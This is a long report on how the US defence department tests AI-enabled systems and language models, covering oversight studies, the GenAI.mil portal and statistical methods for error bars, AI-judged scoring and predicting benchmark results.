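The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023) reported that nobody below the Secretary of the Air Force and the chiefs of the Air and Space Forces had the authority to change how the whole department tested AI. The Air Force had named a chief of AI test and operations in 2022, but he was also a group commander and could not impose changes elsewhere. The committee recommended appointing a general or senior civilian who had experience of both AI and testing, and giving that person the money and authority to act. Its precedent was the Air Force's appointment of General Ellen Pawlikowski, with a dedicated group, after a 2015 study recommended a single leader for experimentation. The committee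 considered that arrangement a success.

The committee also found that testers did not know which requirements to test against. They needed one set for a model on its own and another for the same model inside a larger system, where its behaviour could change. The department's usual requirements process set fixed targets, which suited hardware. For AI, this process could cause delays or lead the department to reject a system that performed better than expected but missed a narrow target. The committee preferred the approach of Project Maven, which applied computer vision to drone video. The Maven team searched existing requirements for needs that commercial algorithms could meet, instead of writing new requirements.

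The Defense Science Board's *Report on Test and Evaluation* (2024), which Congress ordered in the defence authorisation act for 2022, focused more on timing. The board, a panel of outside advisers, argued that testing tied to programme milestones would fail for AI because the sensors, data and algorithms keep changing. It compared three cases. A system that recognises tanks needs few updates, because tanks change slowly, so human testers can check each version and existing methods are generally adequate. A system that counters roadside bombs may need a new version within days or hours, so most testing must be automated, with a tester reviewing the results. An electronic warfare system may have to adapt faster than people can react, so testers cannot approve each change and must instead test the limits on what the system can accept and do beforehand.

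The board did not place language models on this scale. The summariser probably belongs near the roadside bomb case, because its supplier may replace the underlying model several times a year. It would then need automated retesting, which is difficult because a correct summary can take many forms.

DOT&E sponsored the study that dealt most directly with language models. *Development of an Artificial Intelligence (AI) Test Harness* (Freeman, Adams and colleagues, 2024) describes a framework for test software, a simple prototype, and the framework's application to radio-signal classifiers and language models. The classifiers were fairly straightforward to test because open-source tools were widely available. For language models, the team surveyed academic and industrial practice and concluded that testing was "nascent". They called for more research on metrics, data sets and how to combine results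 from several tasks whose objectives may conflict.

Someone has to decide how much each task matters before a single score across tasks is meaningful. Suppose, with invented figures, that a new version of the summariser keeps 95% of key points instead of 90%, but its translations of foreign phrases fall from 96% correct to 88%. Its average over the two tasks drops from 93% to 91.5%. An analyst who never needs translations should still prefer the new version, but one who often needs them should keep the old one.

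Freeman, Adams and colleagues also wanted the department to keep private test sets for each task, to avoid contamination, and recommended dashboards to compare models on military tasks. Their framework treated a language model and a complete system built around one as the same thing, leaving the distinction to later work. That is a serious limitation for the summariser, which depends on both the model and the software that selects the reports and feeds them in.

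Several later changes match these recommendations, although the studies may not have caused them. The manual's independent test dataset is effectively a private test set, but only for the kinds of AI the manual covers. Its rule that testing must continue in service agrees with the board's main argument, and the guidebook likewise treats developmental testing as a continuum. In January 2026, according to DAU, the department replaced the requirements process that the National Academies committee had criticised. A shortage of trained testers was another common complaint, and Defense Acquisition Magazine (2026) lists an online course on planning tests for AI-enabled systems. None of these measures supplies the metrics and methods that Freeman, Adams and colleagues found missing for language models.

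### GenAI.mil

In December 2025, a year after it published the manual, the department announced GenAI.mil, a portal that gives its whole workforce of more than three million service members, civilian employees and contractors access to commercial generative AI models. Google's Gemini was the first product available (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*). By early July 2026, the portal had almost 1.7 million users (Kelley, 2026, *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*). OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok joined the portal on 31 August.

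Vincent reports that the department's press releases indicated all three products had cleared Impact Level 5, the highest authorisation for systems that hold sensitive but unclassified information. The authorisation concerns the security of the environment the model runs in, such as whether an analyst can safely upload a personnel file. It does not assess the quality of the model's answers, including the accuracy of its summaries.

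Measuring the portal's performance would require tests like those in the guidebook, or a trial in which staff did real tasks with and without the portal. DOT&E's latest annual report covers the year to September 2025, before the launch, so the following year's report is the first that could include such a trial.

A dispute over contract terms also affected which models are available. The department had planned to include Anthropic's Claude, but the company insisted on terms that would bar its use for mass surveillance of Americans or in connection with lethal autonomous weapons. The department demanded access for any lawful purpose. It later designated the company a supply-chain risk and ordered staff to stop using its products, and in August 2026 a federal judge ruled those actions illegal. The dispute provides no evidence of how well Claude or its competitors summarise a report.

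The amount of testing should depend on the use. The version of ChatGPT on the portal supports unclassified work with documents in planning, policy, logistics and administration. An error in a travel form does little harm and someone will usually notice it, whereas an error in a logistics plan could leave a unit short of fuel. The Department of Defense manual already matches the amount of operational testing to the risk to the user and the mission. The department could apply that principle to generative AI before it settles the detailed procedures.

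Even for minor tasks, an error rate that one user would barely notice may also matter to the department because so many people use the portal. It has 1.7 million users. If, hypothetically, one in ten asked for one summary a week and 2% of those summaries left out something important, the portal would produce 3,400 flawed summaries every week.

### Speed and independent testing

On 27 May 2025 the Secretary of Defense ordered a comprehensive reorganisation of DOT&E. Jones (2025), who supports the change, argues that well-intentioned structures have struggled to keep up with autonomous platforms and software-dependent systems. Jones wants a leaner, faster test system but thinks it will work only with other changes, including digital test infrastructure, a modern workforce and open reporting of performance.

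Long delays can make test results useless. DOT&E began to oversee a new chemical agent detector for the services in July 2018, and the programme aimed to decide on full-rate production in March 2026, almost eight years later. A language model would be obsolete long before such a process ended. Some faults also appear only in service. The Defense Science Board observed that people learn much about a system after formal testing ends, and it wanted the department to use that knowledge. An official quoted by Vincent described the GenAI.mil approach as "moving at wartime speed", with room to experiment and improve.

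The detector also shows why testing matters. Its programme office had to add a heat sink because the device overheated, and change the software to improve detection and reduce false alarms. Without testing, soldiers would have had to put up with those faults or find them themselves.

DOT&E's figures for the year to September 2025 suggest that such problems are common. Of the 11 systems whose operational effectiveness the office could judge, it found four (36%) fully effective, compared with 53% over the previous nine years. It found only three of 13 systems suitable for use in the field. The others fell short mostly because of poor reliability, safety problems and training shortfalls. A sample of 11 is too small to prove a decline in effectiveness, because if the old rate still held, chance alone would give four or fewer fully effective systems about one year in five. But even over the previous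 nine years, nearly half of the systems judged were not fully effective. These were mostly conventional military systems, so the rates can't be applied to chatbots, though they do show how often a programme can reach operational testing with serious faults.

DOT&E could not fully assess effectiveness, suitability or survivability in ten of its 28 system evaluations that year, because early fielding and early tests had produced too little data. The office has an interest in defending its own work, but it supports the Secretary's strategy to speed up acquisition and wants to reduce or even end the traditional separation between contractor, developmental and operational testing.

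Contractors, developmental testers and operational testers can save time by using data from the same trial. Evaluation can still be independent if someone outside the programme helps to design the trial and can publish an unfavourable conclusion. The dispute is therefore mainly about whether enough such people remain. DOT&E plans to study how recent workforce reductions have affected expertise in high-priority areas. It also reports that tests of AI-enabled systems need people who understand software integration and data analysis.

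Congress has asked for both speed and scrutiny. It asked the Defense Science Board to study which testing work has little value and to consider, as one option, having a single office oversee all testing. The defence authorisation process for 2025 produced a proposal for a pilot test cell inside the Defense Innovation Unit, the department's link to commercial technology companies. DOT&E commented on the unit's draft report in April 2025. At the Senate Armed Services Committee's request, DOT&E has also reported on testing whether AI systems can survive attack.

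The argument for learning about generative AI by using it is strongest where users can see its mistakes. A programmer usually discovers that generated code does not run. But an analyst who reads a fluent summary of twenty reports may never discover that it omitted the most important one, and the error would then not appear in user feedback, however many people used the tool. To find such errors, the department would have to pay someone to compare a sample of the portal's summaries with their sources.

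## How certain is a test score, and how much testing is enough?

Suppose the department had someone compare 500 of the portal's summaries with their sources, and 410 of them kept every important point, a score of 82%. Another 500 summaries from the same system might score 80% or 85%, so the score is an estimate, and readers need to know how far off it could be. Statisticians worked out how to calculate this long before language models existed, but few benchmark developers calculate it. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) adapted the standard methods to language models, and later researchers have extended and criticised it.

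### Where the variation comes from

A model may happen to be good at the questions the testers picked. Because it selects text partly at random, it may also answer a question correctly on one run and wrongly on the next. The wording of the prompt can change the answer, and the judgement of the scorer, whether a person or another AI model, can change the mark. *Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars* adds hardware and randomness in the test environment to these sources of uncertainty.

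In *Advancing the Test Science of LLM-enabled Systems*, O'Brien (2025) lists for defence testers dozens of factors that could affect a result. They include jargon, typing errors and mistaken assumptions in the prompt, as well as factors related to the user or the documents, such as poorly scanned pages. O'Brien suggests asking the same question with and without a typing error to see what difference it makes.

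Asking more questions reduces only some of this variation. Chance differences from the choice of questions and the randomness in the model's answers tend to average out over hundreds of questions. But if the testers put the same clumsy instruction before every question, or the scorer is always too lenient, the error affects all 500 results, and asking another 500 questions would not reduce it. The standard formulas leave out such shared errors, so the real uncertainty is often larger than the error bar.

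### The error bar on one score

The standard error of a test score is the typical distance between the score and the model's true accuracy. If a model answers a share *p* of *n* independent questions correctly, the standard error is √(p(1−p)/n). For a score of 82% on 500 questions, that is √(0.82 × 0.18/500), or about 1.7 percentage points.

A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score, here from 78.6% to 85.4%. If testers repeated the test many times with new questions, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true accuracy. Halving the width of the interval takes four times as many questions.

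*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes two meanings of "true accuracy". Benchmark accuracy is performance on the fixed set of questions in the test, while generalised accuracy is performance on all the questions that could have been in it. A buyer who will ask new questions needs the generalised figure, which is less certain because the estimate depends on which questions the testers drew. According to NIST's summary, two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalised accuracy.

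Keller and colleagues recommend a generalised linear mixed model, which is closely related to item response theory. On data from 22 models and three benchmarks, this method gave narrower intervals for generalised accuracy than simpler methods did, but it relies on more assumptions.

The method also separates variation between questions from inconsistency on the same question. NIST describes two tasks on which the models averaged about 83%. In one, they solved word problems about simple tables, and in the other, they judged whether logical arguments were valid. The models were more consistent when a table question was repeated than when a logic question was, but their performance varied more across the table questions. A tester would therefore gain less from repeating the table questions than from repeating the logic ones.

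Miller calculates that if question difficulty is spread evenly, having the model answer every question twice reduces the variance of the score (the square of its standard error) by a third, and having it answer four times halves the variance. Repetition cannot reduce the variance by more than two-thirds, because the score still depends on which questions were chosen.

Miller advises against turning off the random selection just to reduce noise, although doing so looks cheaper. On a true-or-false question, a model that was right 60% of the time would then always be right, and one right 40% of the time would always be wrong. Testers would get repeatable answers, but from a system that behaves differently from the one in use.

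### Comparing two models on 500 questions

Suppose an organisation is choosing between two models for its summarising assistant. Testers ask both the same 500 questions about archived reports. Model A answers 82% correctly and model B 78%. In this invented example, the conclusion depends heavily on how the testers analyse the results.

| Analysis | A's lead, in points | What a buyer should conclude |
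|---|---|---|
| Two independent samples | 4 ± 5.0 | The test has not shown which model is better |
| Paired by question | 4 ± 2.7 | A is probably better, by somewhere between 1 and 7 points |
| Paired, with questions in groups | 4 ± 4.6 | A is the better bet, but the lead could still be chance |

The first analysis uses only the two scores. The standard error of their difference is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors, which comes to 2.5 points. The interval for the difference runs from −1 to +9 points, so the models could be equally good or A could be far better.

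This wastes information, because both models answered the same questions. Suppose A alone was right on 35 of them and B alone on 15. On the other 450, both were right or both were wrong. Scoring each question +1, −1 or 0 gives an average of 0.04 and a variance of 0.10 − 0.04², or 0.0984. The standard error is then √(0.0984/500), or 1.4 points. Pairing helps because hard questions tend to be hard for both models, and that shared difficulty cancels out. The buyer needs each model's result on every question to do this, so a published table of averages is not enough.

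Pairing still assumes that the questions are independent. Suppose the testers wrote ten questions about each of 50 bundles of reports. If A handles one badly scanned bundle better than B, it will probably score higher on several of that bundle's questions. When the paired differences have correlation ρ within groups of *m* questions, the variance grows by a factor called the design effect, 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ. With ρ = 0.2 and *m* = 10, the design effect is 2.8, and the interval widens by a factor of √2.8, or about 1.67. The 500 questions then provide about as much information as 179 independent ones.

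Only the last interval is right, because the questions came in groups and both models answered them. The buyer can't choose another analysis just because it gives a clearer answer. If the models cost the same, the buyer should still choose A, because four points is the best estimate of its lead. If A costs much more, it makes sense to test on more groups of questions before choosing.

Miller found that accounting for the grouping of questions tripled the standard error on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. It increased the standard error by only 10% on RACE-H, another reading test.

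### Planning the size of a test

Testers can calculate how many questions they need before running a test. They choose the smallest difference that would matter, δ, and how often they want to detect it if it exists. For a detection rate of 80% and a false alarm rate of 5%, Miller's formula is n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × V/δ², where V is the variance of the paired differences. In Miller's example, detecting a three-point difference takes about 969 independent questions. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), best-practice guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, also recommends this kind of calculation, called a power analysis, when choosing a benchmark. The network's members include the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and the European Union.

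With the variance from the 500-question example, detecting a four-point lead takes about 480 independent questions, or about 1,350 if there are ten per bundle. Doubling the test to 1,000 questions would narrow the interval from ±4.6 points to ±4.3 if the added questions were about the same 50 bundles, but to ±3.3 if they were about 50 new ones.

*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) measured this effect on GSM-Symbolic, a benchmark that produces many variants of each school mathematics problem from a template. Across repeated tests of 100 problems, the standard deviation of the score was 2.7 points when the problems came from 100 templates and 9.2 points when they came from ten. With ten templates, intervals meant to contain the true score 95% of the time did so only about half the time if they ignored the grouping. The effect was smaller on SWE-bench Verified, where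 40 tasks from two software projects gave as much information as about 26 tasks chosen at random.

A test with very few sources can't show how much the sources differ. Qiu therefore estimated the correlation from earlier results. For SWE-bench Verified, ten earlier submissions were enough to predict the spread for a typical new system to within about 3%, unless all the tasks came from one project. A tester could do the same for the summariser with results from an earlier model. Because ρ varies between systems, the tester should check it again afterwards.

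Adding more questions may also fail to help when the model is only one part of the system. An AI agent, which pursues a task over many steps, combines a model with a scaffold, the software that gives the model tools and turns its outputs into actions. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) analysed results from 22 agent benchmarks and scored, from 0 to 1, how well each ranking would hold up under new conditions. Rankings of complete systems scored at least 0.94, but rankings of the underlying models scored between 0.15 and 0.84, because some models work better with one scaffold than with another.

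Even an unlimited number of extra tasks would have raised the reliability of the model rankings by at most 0.10. With unlimited tasks and *k* scaffolds, the reliability on one benchmark is V₁/(V₁ + V₂/k), where V₁ is the variance between models and V₂ is the variance from how well particular models suit particular scaffolds. If V₂ is half of V₁, reliability cannot exceed 0.67 with one scaffold but could reach 0.89 with four. An organisation that plans to put a model into its own software should test it there, though one buying a finished agent can largely ignore this problem.

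Using more varied tasks also helps. Hardy and colleagues estimate that spreading the same number of tasks over nine benchmarks instead of one would raise the reliability of a general ranking from 0.44 to 0.75.

### Small tests and rare failures

The simple interval relies on the central limit theorem, by which the average of many independent results roughly follows a bell curve. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, warn against relying on the theorem with fewer than a few hundred questions. They simulated tests of models whose true accuracy they knew. With 100 questions, 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time, and smaller tests did worse. In small tests with grouped questions, Miller's correction for grouping also gave intervals that were too narrow.

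The problem is most obvious when a model gets everything right. For 20 correct answers out of 20, the formula gives a standard error of zero and an interval of 100% ± 0. Bowyer and colleagues recommend either the Wilson interval, which here runs from 84% to 100%, or Bayesian methods, which are easier to extend to grouped questions and paired comparisons. For 410 correct answers out of 500, the Wilson interval is 78.4% to 85.1%, almost the same as the formula's. Their advice therefore matters most for the small expert-written tests that organisations build for their own tasks.

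A test run with no failures still puts an upper limit on the plausible failure rate. If each trial fails with probability *p*, the chance that *n* independent trials all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers can rule out, with 95% confidence, any *p* that would make a run with no failures less than 5% likely. The highest *p* they can't rule out satisfies (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3, and for small *p*, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so **p ≈ 3/n**.

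Showing that a system drops a vital warning in fewer than 1 in 1,000 summaries therefore takes about 3,000 trials without a failure. A single failure in those 3,000 would raise the upper bound on the failure rate to about 1 in 630. Even a system with a true failure rate of 1 in 2,000, half the permitted rate, would have only a 22% chance of completing 3,000 trials without a failure.

Repeated runs on the same material don't count as independent trials. If testers run 30 bundles 100 times each and failure depends entirely on the bundle, they have only 30 independent trials, and the bound is about 10%.

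The bound also applies only to the conditions that the testers sampled. Suppose the summariser fails on 5% of badly scanned bundles and never on others, and that scans make up 1% of the test but 30% of the work in one office. The 3,000 trials include 30 scanned bundles, and the chance that all 30 pass is about 21%. The testers could then report a failure rate below 1 in 1,000, while the office experienced 15 in 1,000. If the test included no scans, even a million trials without a failure would provide no evidence about them. An attacker raises the failure rate further by looking for inputs that fail. Changes to the system can also invalidate the bound.

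Testers can reduce the mismatch by sampling from real use or by testing each important condition separately. Separate testing is labour-intensive, because bounding the failure rate at 1 in 1,000 for each of five kinds of document takes about 15,000 trials without a failure. If an expert needs 20 minutes to check each summary, that is 5,000 hours of work.

### When an AI model does the scoring

To avoid this expense, many evaluators have another AI model mark the answers. The marking model's mistakes do not simply average out. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, describe a scorer by its sensitivity, the share of correct answers it accepts, and its specificity, the share of wrong answers it rejects.

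A scorer with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 70% accepts 90% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones. If a model answered 50 of 100 questions correctly, the scorer would accept 45 of its correct answers and 15 of its wrong ones, for a score of 60%. A model that is right 95% of the time would score 87%. The scorer overstates the accuracy of weak models and understates that of strong ones, so they look more alike than they are.

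People can estimate both error rates by marking a sample of the answers themselves. A formula from epidemiology, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, then corrects the score:

corrected accuracy = (raw score + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

With this scorer, a raw score of 78% becomes 80% after correction. The correction adds uncertainty because the human-marked sample is limited too. If the test has 500 answers and people mark 100 correct and 100 wrong answers, the formula from Lee and colleagues gives an interval of roughly ±10 points, compared with under ±4 for a perfect scorer.

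In an example from Lee and colleagues, about 200 human-marked answers keep the whole interval narrower than 10 points. The case is favourable because it assumes an unlimited number of machine-marked answers and because the corrected score is zero, so the interval cannot extend below it. Lee and colleagues also assume that the human markers agree or have a rule for settling disagreements, which may be difficult for summaries.

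An imperfect scorer also weakens the bound on rare failures. If it detects only half of the dropped warnings, 3,000 trials with no detected failures show that the true rate is below 1 in 500, instead of 1 in 1,000.

Comparing models is riskier, because the scorer may treat them differently. The international network advises evaluators to use the same criteria and scorer for every model, and to check automated scores against human judgements on a representative sample. Using the same scorer is sensible but doesn't guarantee equal treatment. Suppose it accepts 90% of model B's correct answers but only 85% of model A's, perhaps because A writes more tersely. A's true accuracy of 82% becomes a raw score of 75.1%, and B's 78% becomes 76.8%, so the worse model leads by 1.7 points. If the testers then correct both scores using the error rates they measured on B, its lead grows to 2.8 points.

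Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a reversal of this kind in real data. Two AI scorers marked answers from two smaller models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Fiedler measured scorer quality as sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which is 1 for a perfect scorer and 0 for guesswork. On biology questions, one scorer's quality was 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's, where it may have been no better than guessing. Using the same error rates for both models produced a confident estimate of the difference between them, but with the wrong sign.

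A method called PPI++ avoids sharing error rates. It starts with human marks on a sample of each model's own answers, then uses the AI scorer's marks on the full test to make the estimate more precise. In Fiedler's simulations, its intervals remained reliable even with poor scorers. Lee and colleagues object that methods of this type can become biased when the human-marked sample differs from the test, so they prefer the Rogan–Gladen correction. Testers can largely avoid both problems by having people mark a random sample of each model's answers from the test itself, but they then have to pay for a new human-marked sample for every model they compare and every time a supplier replaces a model.

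## Can test results predict performance on tasks that were not tested?

Marking every new model's answers is expensive, so testers would like to ask fewer questions and predict how the model would do on the rest. They have to rely on prediction anyway, because no test can include everything that users will later ask. Researchers have been most successful at predicting a model's score on a whole benchmark from its answers to part of it. Predicting whether a model will succeed on one particular input is much harder. The US defence department is paying mathematicians to find out whether such predictions can come with guarantees.

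### Ability and difficulty

Testers can save effort because some questions reveal more about a model than others, and item response theory measures how much. The Rasch model, which Truong and colleagues used to find faulty questions, describes each question only by its difficulty. A common extension adds the question's discrimination, which is how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones:

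P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability, *b* is the question's difficulty and *a* is its discrimination. A model has a 50% chance of correctly answering a question whose difficulty equals its ability. With *a* = 1, a model of ability 1 answers a question of difficulty 0 correctly 73% of the time, and a question of difficulty 2 only 27% of the time. With *a* = 2, its chances are 88% and 12%.

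One answer gives a²P(1 − P) units of information about ability, where P is the chance of a correct answer. The standard error of the ability estimate is 1 divided by the square root of the total information. A hundred questions whose difficulty matches the model's ability, with a = 1, give 25 units of information and therefore a standard error of 0.2. If every question were three units below the model's ability on the ability scale, the model would get 95% of them right, and testers would need about 550 questions to reach the same standard error.

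To predict a full score, testers first estimate the difficulty and discrimination of every question from earlier models' answers. They then ask the new model a few questions, estimate its ability, and calculate its chance of answering each remaining question correctly. Suppose a benchmark has 8,000 questions of difficulty 0 and 2,000 of difficulty 2, all with a discrimination of 1. Testers ask a new model 100 of them and estimate its ability at 1. Its predicted score is 0.8 × 73% + 0.2 × 27%, or 64%, with a standard error of about 4.4 points.

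The plain average of 100 randomly chosen answers would have a standard error of 4.8 points, so using the theory has reduced the error very little so far. Questions with high discrimination reduce it more. If the benchmark also included 100 questions with a = 2 and a difficulty close to 1, asking those instead would cut the standard error to about 2 points. Testers would need about 600 randomly chosen questions to match that.

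In *tinyBenchmarks*, Maia Polo, Weber and colleagues (2024) applied the idea to MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and selected 100 of its about 14,000 questions. Estimates from their best method missed the full score by less than 2 points on average. For a model that scores 70% on the full test, its score on 100 random questions would typically miss by 3.7 points.

Item response theory has two weaknesses here. When it adds up the information from many questions, it assumes that a model's answers are related only through its ability. *Enough is enough*, a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that real answers break this assumption, so each added question contributes less information than the formula suggests. Grouped questions widen an error bar for the same reason. The theory also requires earlier models' answers to each question, so it cannot estimate how hard a report is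 to summarise if no model has yet summarised it.

### Predicting the score of a stronger model

The choice of questions may matter less than it seems. Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*, compared 11 prediction methods on 19 benchmarks, each with full results from at least 84 models. They split the models into "source" and "target" groups. To predict a target model's full score, each method could use all the source models' answers but at most 50 of the target model's own.

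When Zhang and colleagues split the models at random, a simple method beat most of the others. It took 50 random questions and used the source models to fit a formula that converts answers on those 50 into a score for the full test. On average, its error was 37% smaller than the error from simply averaging the answers to 50 random questions. Selecting the questions carefully added little.

Predictions were less accurate when the target models were better than the source models. On ImageNet, an image-recognition benchmark, the simple method more than halved the error if the source models covered the full range of accuracy. If the source models all scored below 80%, it still worked for similar targets but did much worse for stronger ones. For those stronger targets, most methods failed to beat the plain average. A likely reason is that questions every earlier model got wrong look alike in the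 old data, so testers cannot tell which ones a stronger model will solve. This matters because the organisations that most need a prediction are usually testing a model that is better than its predecessors.

Zhang and colleagues found one method that still worked, because it uses a new model's score on a sample of questions to correct the prediction. Suppose testers predict from the old data that the model will score 70% on the whole benchmark and 72% on a random sample of 50 questions. If it scores 80% on the sample, the sample prediction was 8 points too low, so they add 8 points to the overall prediction and report 78%. The correction has some random error, but errors in the old data no longer make the estimates consistently too high or too low.

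The method beat the plain average even for stronger models, though only modestly. Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao (2026) report a less favourable result in *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression*. They trained the methods on weaker models and tested them on the top 30%. The plain average beat every method except the corrected one, and those two had overlapping confidence intervals.

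*Efficient Evaluation of LLM Performance with Statistical Guarantees* (Wu, Nair and Candès, 2026) combines the correction with a better choice of questions. The method estimates several abilities for each past model and how much each question depends on them. For a new model, it starts from the average of past models, picks a question, records whether the answer is right, updates its estimate and picks again. It favours questions whose outcome is hard to predict and, early on, those that reveal most about the model's abilities. Every question keeps some chance of being picked.

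The last condition makes the correction possible. The method adds each prediction error to the estimate, but gives less weight to errors on questions it was likely to pick. If a question was three times as likely to be picked as in a random draw, its error counts a third as much. The estimate is then correct on average even if the old data describe the new model badly, although poor data widen the confidence interval.

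Wu and colleagues tested this on answers from about 4,400 public models to 21,600 questions. They used the older half of the models as history and predicted the scores of the newer half. With 1,500 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, the method gave intervals as narrow as about 7,500 random questions would. The 95% intervals contained the true score close to 95% of the time, for old and recent models and for weak and strong ones. The advantage depends on how much history is available. It was small when Wu and colleagues kept only 0.1% of the past answers, and at most 1.32-fold on a benchmark with no history, for which they transferred what they had learned from another benchmark.

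This is probably the most useful of these methods for an organisation that retests often. Suppose experts had to mark 1,000 of the assistant's summaries, at 20 minutes each, whenever its supplier changed the model. A fivefold reduction would cut the work from 333 hours to 67. A single office should expect a smaller reduction, because it will not have records of thousands of past models. It would also have to mark each summary as a pass or a fail, because the method does not yet handle finer scores.

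The guarantee covers only benchmark accuracy, so it gives no protection if next year's reports differ from those in the bank of stored questions.

### From one benchmark to another

Prediction can also let evaluators skip whole benchmarks. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (Zeng and Papailiopoulos, 2026) collected published scores for 84 recent models on 133 benchmarks. Developers and independent testers had reported only 2,604 of the 11,172 possible scores, or 23.3%. Two numbers per model explained over 90% of the variation in scores on benchmarks that the models shared.

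In simplified form, their method gives each model two numbers and each benchmark two weights. It multiplies each number by the matching weight, adds the results and converts the sum into a percentage with the same S-shaped curve as in item response theory. If a model's numbers are 1.5 and 0.5 and a benchmark's weights are both 0.6, the sum is 1.2, which converts to a score of 77%. A few known scores determine a new model's two numbers, which can then be used to predict its score on every other benchmark.

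Zeng and Papailiopoulos hid some of the known scores and predicted them with a median error of 4.6 points. When they chose five benchmarks whose scores best predict the rest, the error was 3.93 points. The five cover graduate-level science, very hard expert questions, competitive programming, general knowledge and visual puzzles. A cheaper set of five gave an error of 4.55 points. In a more realistic trial, they predicted the results of 27 newly released models with a median error of 4.83 points, using only scores published before each release and five scores from the new model.

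An error of this size is acceptable for deciding whether a benchmark is worth running, the use Zeng and Papailiopoulos had in mind. It is too large for choosing between leading models, and half the predictions have larger errors. For a model that scores 70% on the target benchmark, estimating that score from 50 random questions would give a median error of about 4.4 points. Predicting from other benchmarks therefore makes most sense where running even 50 tasks is expensive, as it can be for AI agents.

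The published scores are also inconsistent because testers used different prompts, settings and software. Zeng and Papailiopoulos note that changing the evaluation harness alone can move a score by more than 5 points. Their predictions therefore estimate the score someone would publish, which may differ from the result of a controlled test. They also caution that a benchmark can still be worth running when its score is predictable, because the individual answers show where a model fails.

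The two-number pattern fits Desai and colleagues' finding that tests of reasoning and knowledge rank models in much the same way. Summarisation was the exception in that study, so a buyer of the summarising assistant has little reason to expect an error of only 4 or 5 points. The method also needs a benchmark that already has scores from several models. Zeng and Papailiopoulos kept only benchmarks with scores from at least eight models, and a new in-house test would have no scores.

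### Predicting individual answers

An analyst with a bundle of reports wants to know whether an AI assistant will summarise that bundle correctly. A system that is right 90% of the time is easier to use safely if its failures are predictable, because people can then take over the cases where it is likely to fail. *PredictaBoard* (Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues, 2025) measured how predictable language models' failures are.

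Pacchiardi and colleagues used a second program, called an assessor, to estimate the chance that a model will answer a question correctly before the model is given the question. An assessor learns from the model's past successes and failures. It receives each question as an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text, with similar texts getting similar numbers. The researchers combined four kinds of embedding with three standard learning methods to make 12 assessors for each of 41 models, or 492 model-assessor pairs.

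They then scored each model and its assessor together. Suppose a model answers 750 of 1,000 questions correctly. If the assessor lets it answer only the 400 questions it is predicted to be most likely to get right, and it gets 360 of those right, its accuracy on the questions it answers rises from 75% to 90%. The pair can then handle 40% of the work at that accuracy, and people must do the other 60%. Scoring the two together avoids rewarding a model that is predictable only because it always fails.

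Most assessors did little better than chance, which is an AUC of 0.5, and only a few reached an AUC near 0.7. The best pairs could handle a good share of MMLU-Pro questions if users tolerated a 20% error rate, but that share fell sharply at 10% and was close to zero below 5%. Results were worse when assessors trained on MMLU-Pro predicted answers to BIG-Bench Hard, a different collection of reasoning tasks.

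These assessors were simple, and the strongest model in the study was a 2024 version of GPT-4o. *PredictaBoard* also allows assessors that examine a model's internal activity, which might do better. The results are still a warning for designs like the runtime assurance in the Department of Defense guidebook, where a module decides when to hand over to a safer alternative. An assessor could act as that module for the summariser, but one barely better than chance would send analysts many bundles that the summariser could have handled and let through many that it could not.

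Average scores are much easier to predict than single answers because errors in the individual predictions cancel out. A tester may know that a model will get about 80% of a thousand questions right but have almost no idea which ones it will miss.

### DARPA's search for guarantees

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk research for the US defence department, wants more dependable predictions than these. Its Artificial Intelligence Quantified (AIQ) programme tests the hypothesis that mathematics, combined with better measurement and modelling, can guarantee what an AI system will be able to do. The programme also aims to explain when and why a capability will or will not appear.

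DARPA's *Creating the AIQ Test* (2024) compares the task with designing bridges, jets and rockets, which engineers can do reliably because they have mathematical descriptions of the physical world. Testers have such a description for the radar. According to DARPA's *AIQ* page, current tests resemble quizzes for people, and there is no reason to expect a model to give the same answer even when a question is simply reworded. DARPA plans to work with NIST on the AIQ programme.

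DARPA's 2024 call for proposals, *Artificial Intelligence Quantified*, states that existing assessment methods have no rigorous theory behind them. As an example, it cites research showing that abilities which seemed to emerge suddenly as models grew were a product of poor scoring. Suppose a model's accuracy on each digit of a ten-digit sum rises steadily from 80% to 95%, and its errors are independent. The share of sums that are entirely correct then jumps from 11% to 60%. A tester who scored only complete sums would see a sudden new ability, but could have predicted the improvement by scoring each digit.

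AIQ addresses capabilities at three levels. The last column of the table applies each level to the summarising assistant.

| Level | What researchers try to predict | How DARPA planned to check it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specific problems | A model's result on problems left out of the data | Compare the prediction with the test value; the two should be within 5% | Predict the score on 100 bundles from results on 400 others |
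| Classes of problems | Responses across a whole region of related problems, defined by language ability, type of problem and subject | Count how many responses the method predicts correctly | Predict which logistics reports the assistant will summarise well |
| Natural classes | Which model architecture suits a class of problems | Ask the method to choose the best model, such as Llama or Phi-2 for logical reasoning | Choose between two designs before training either |

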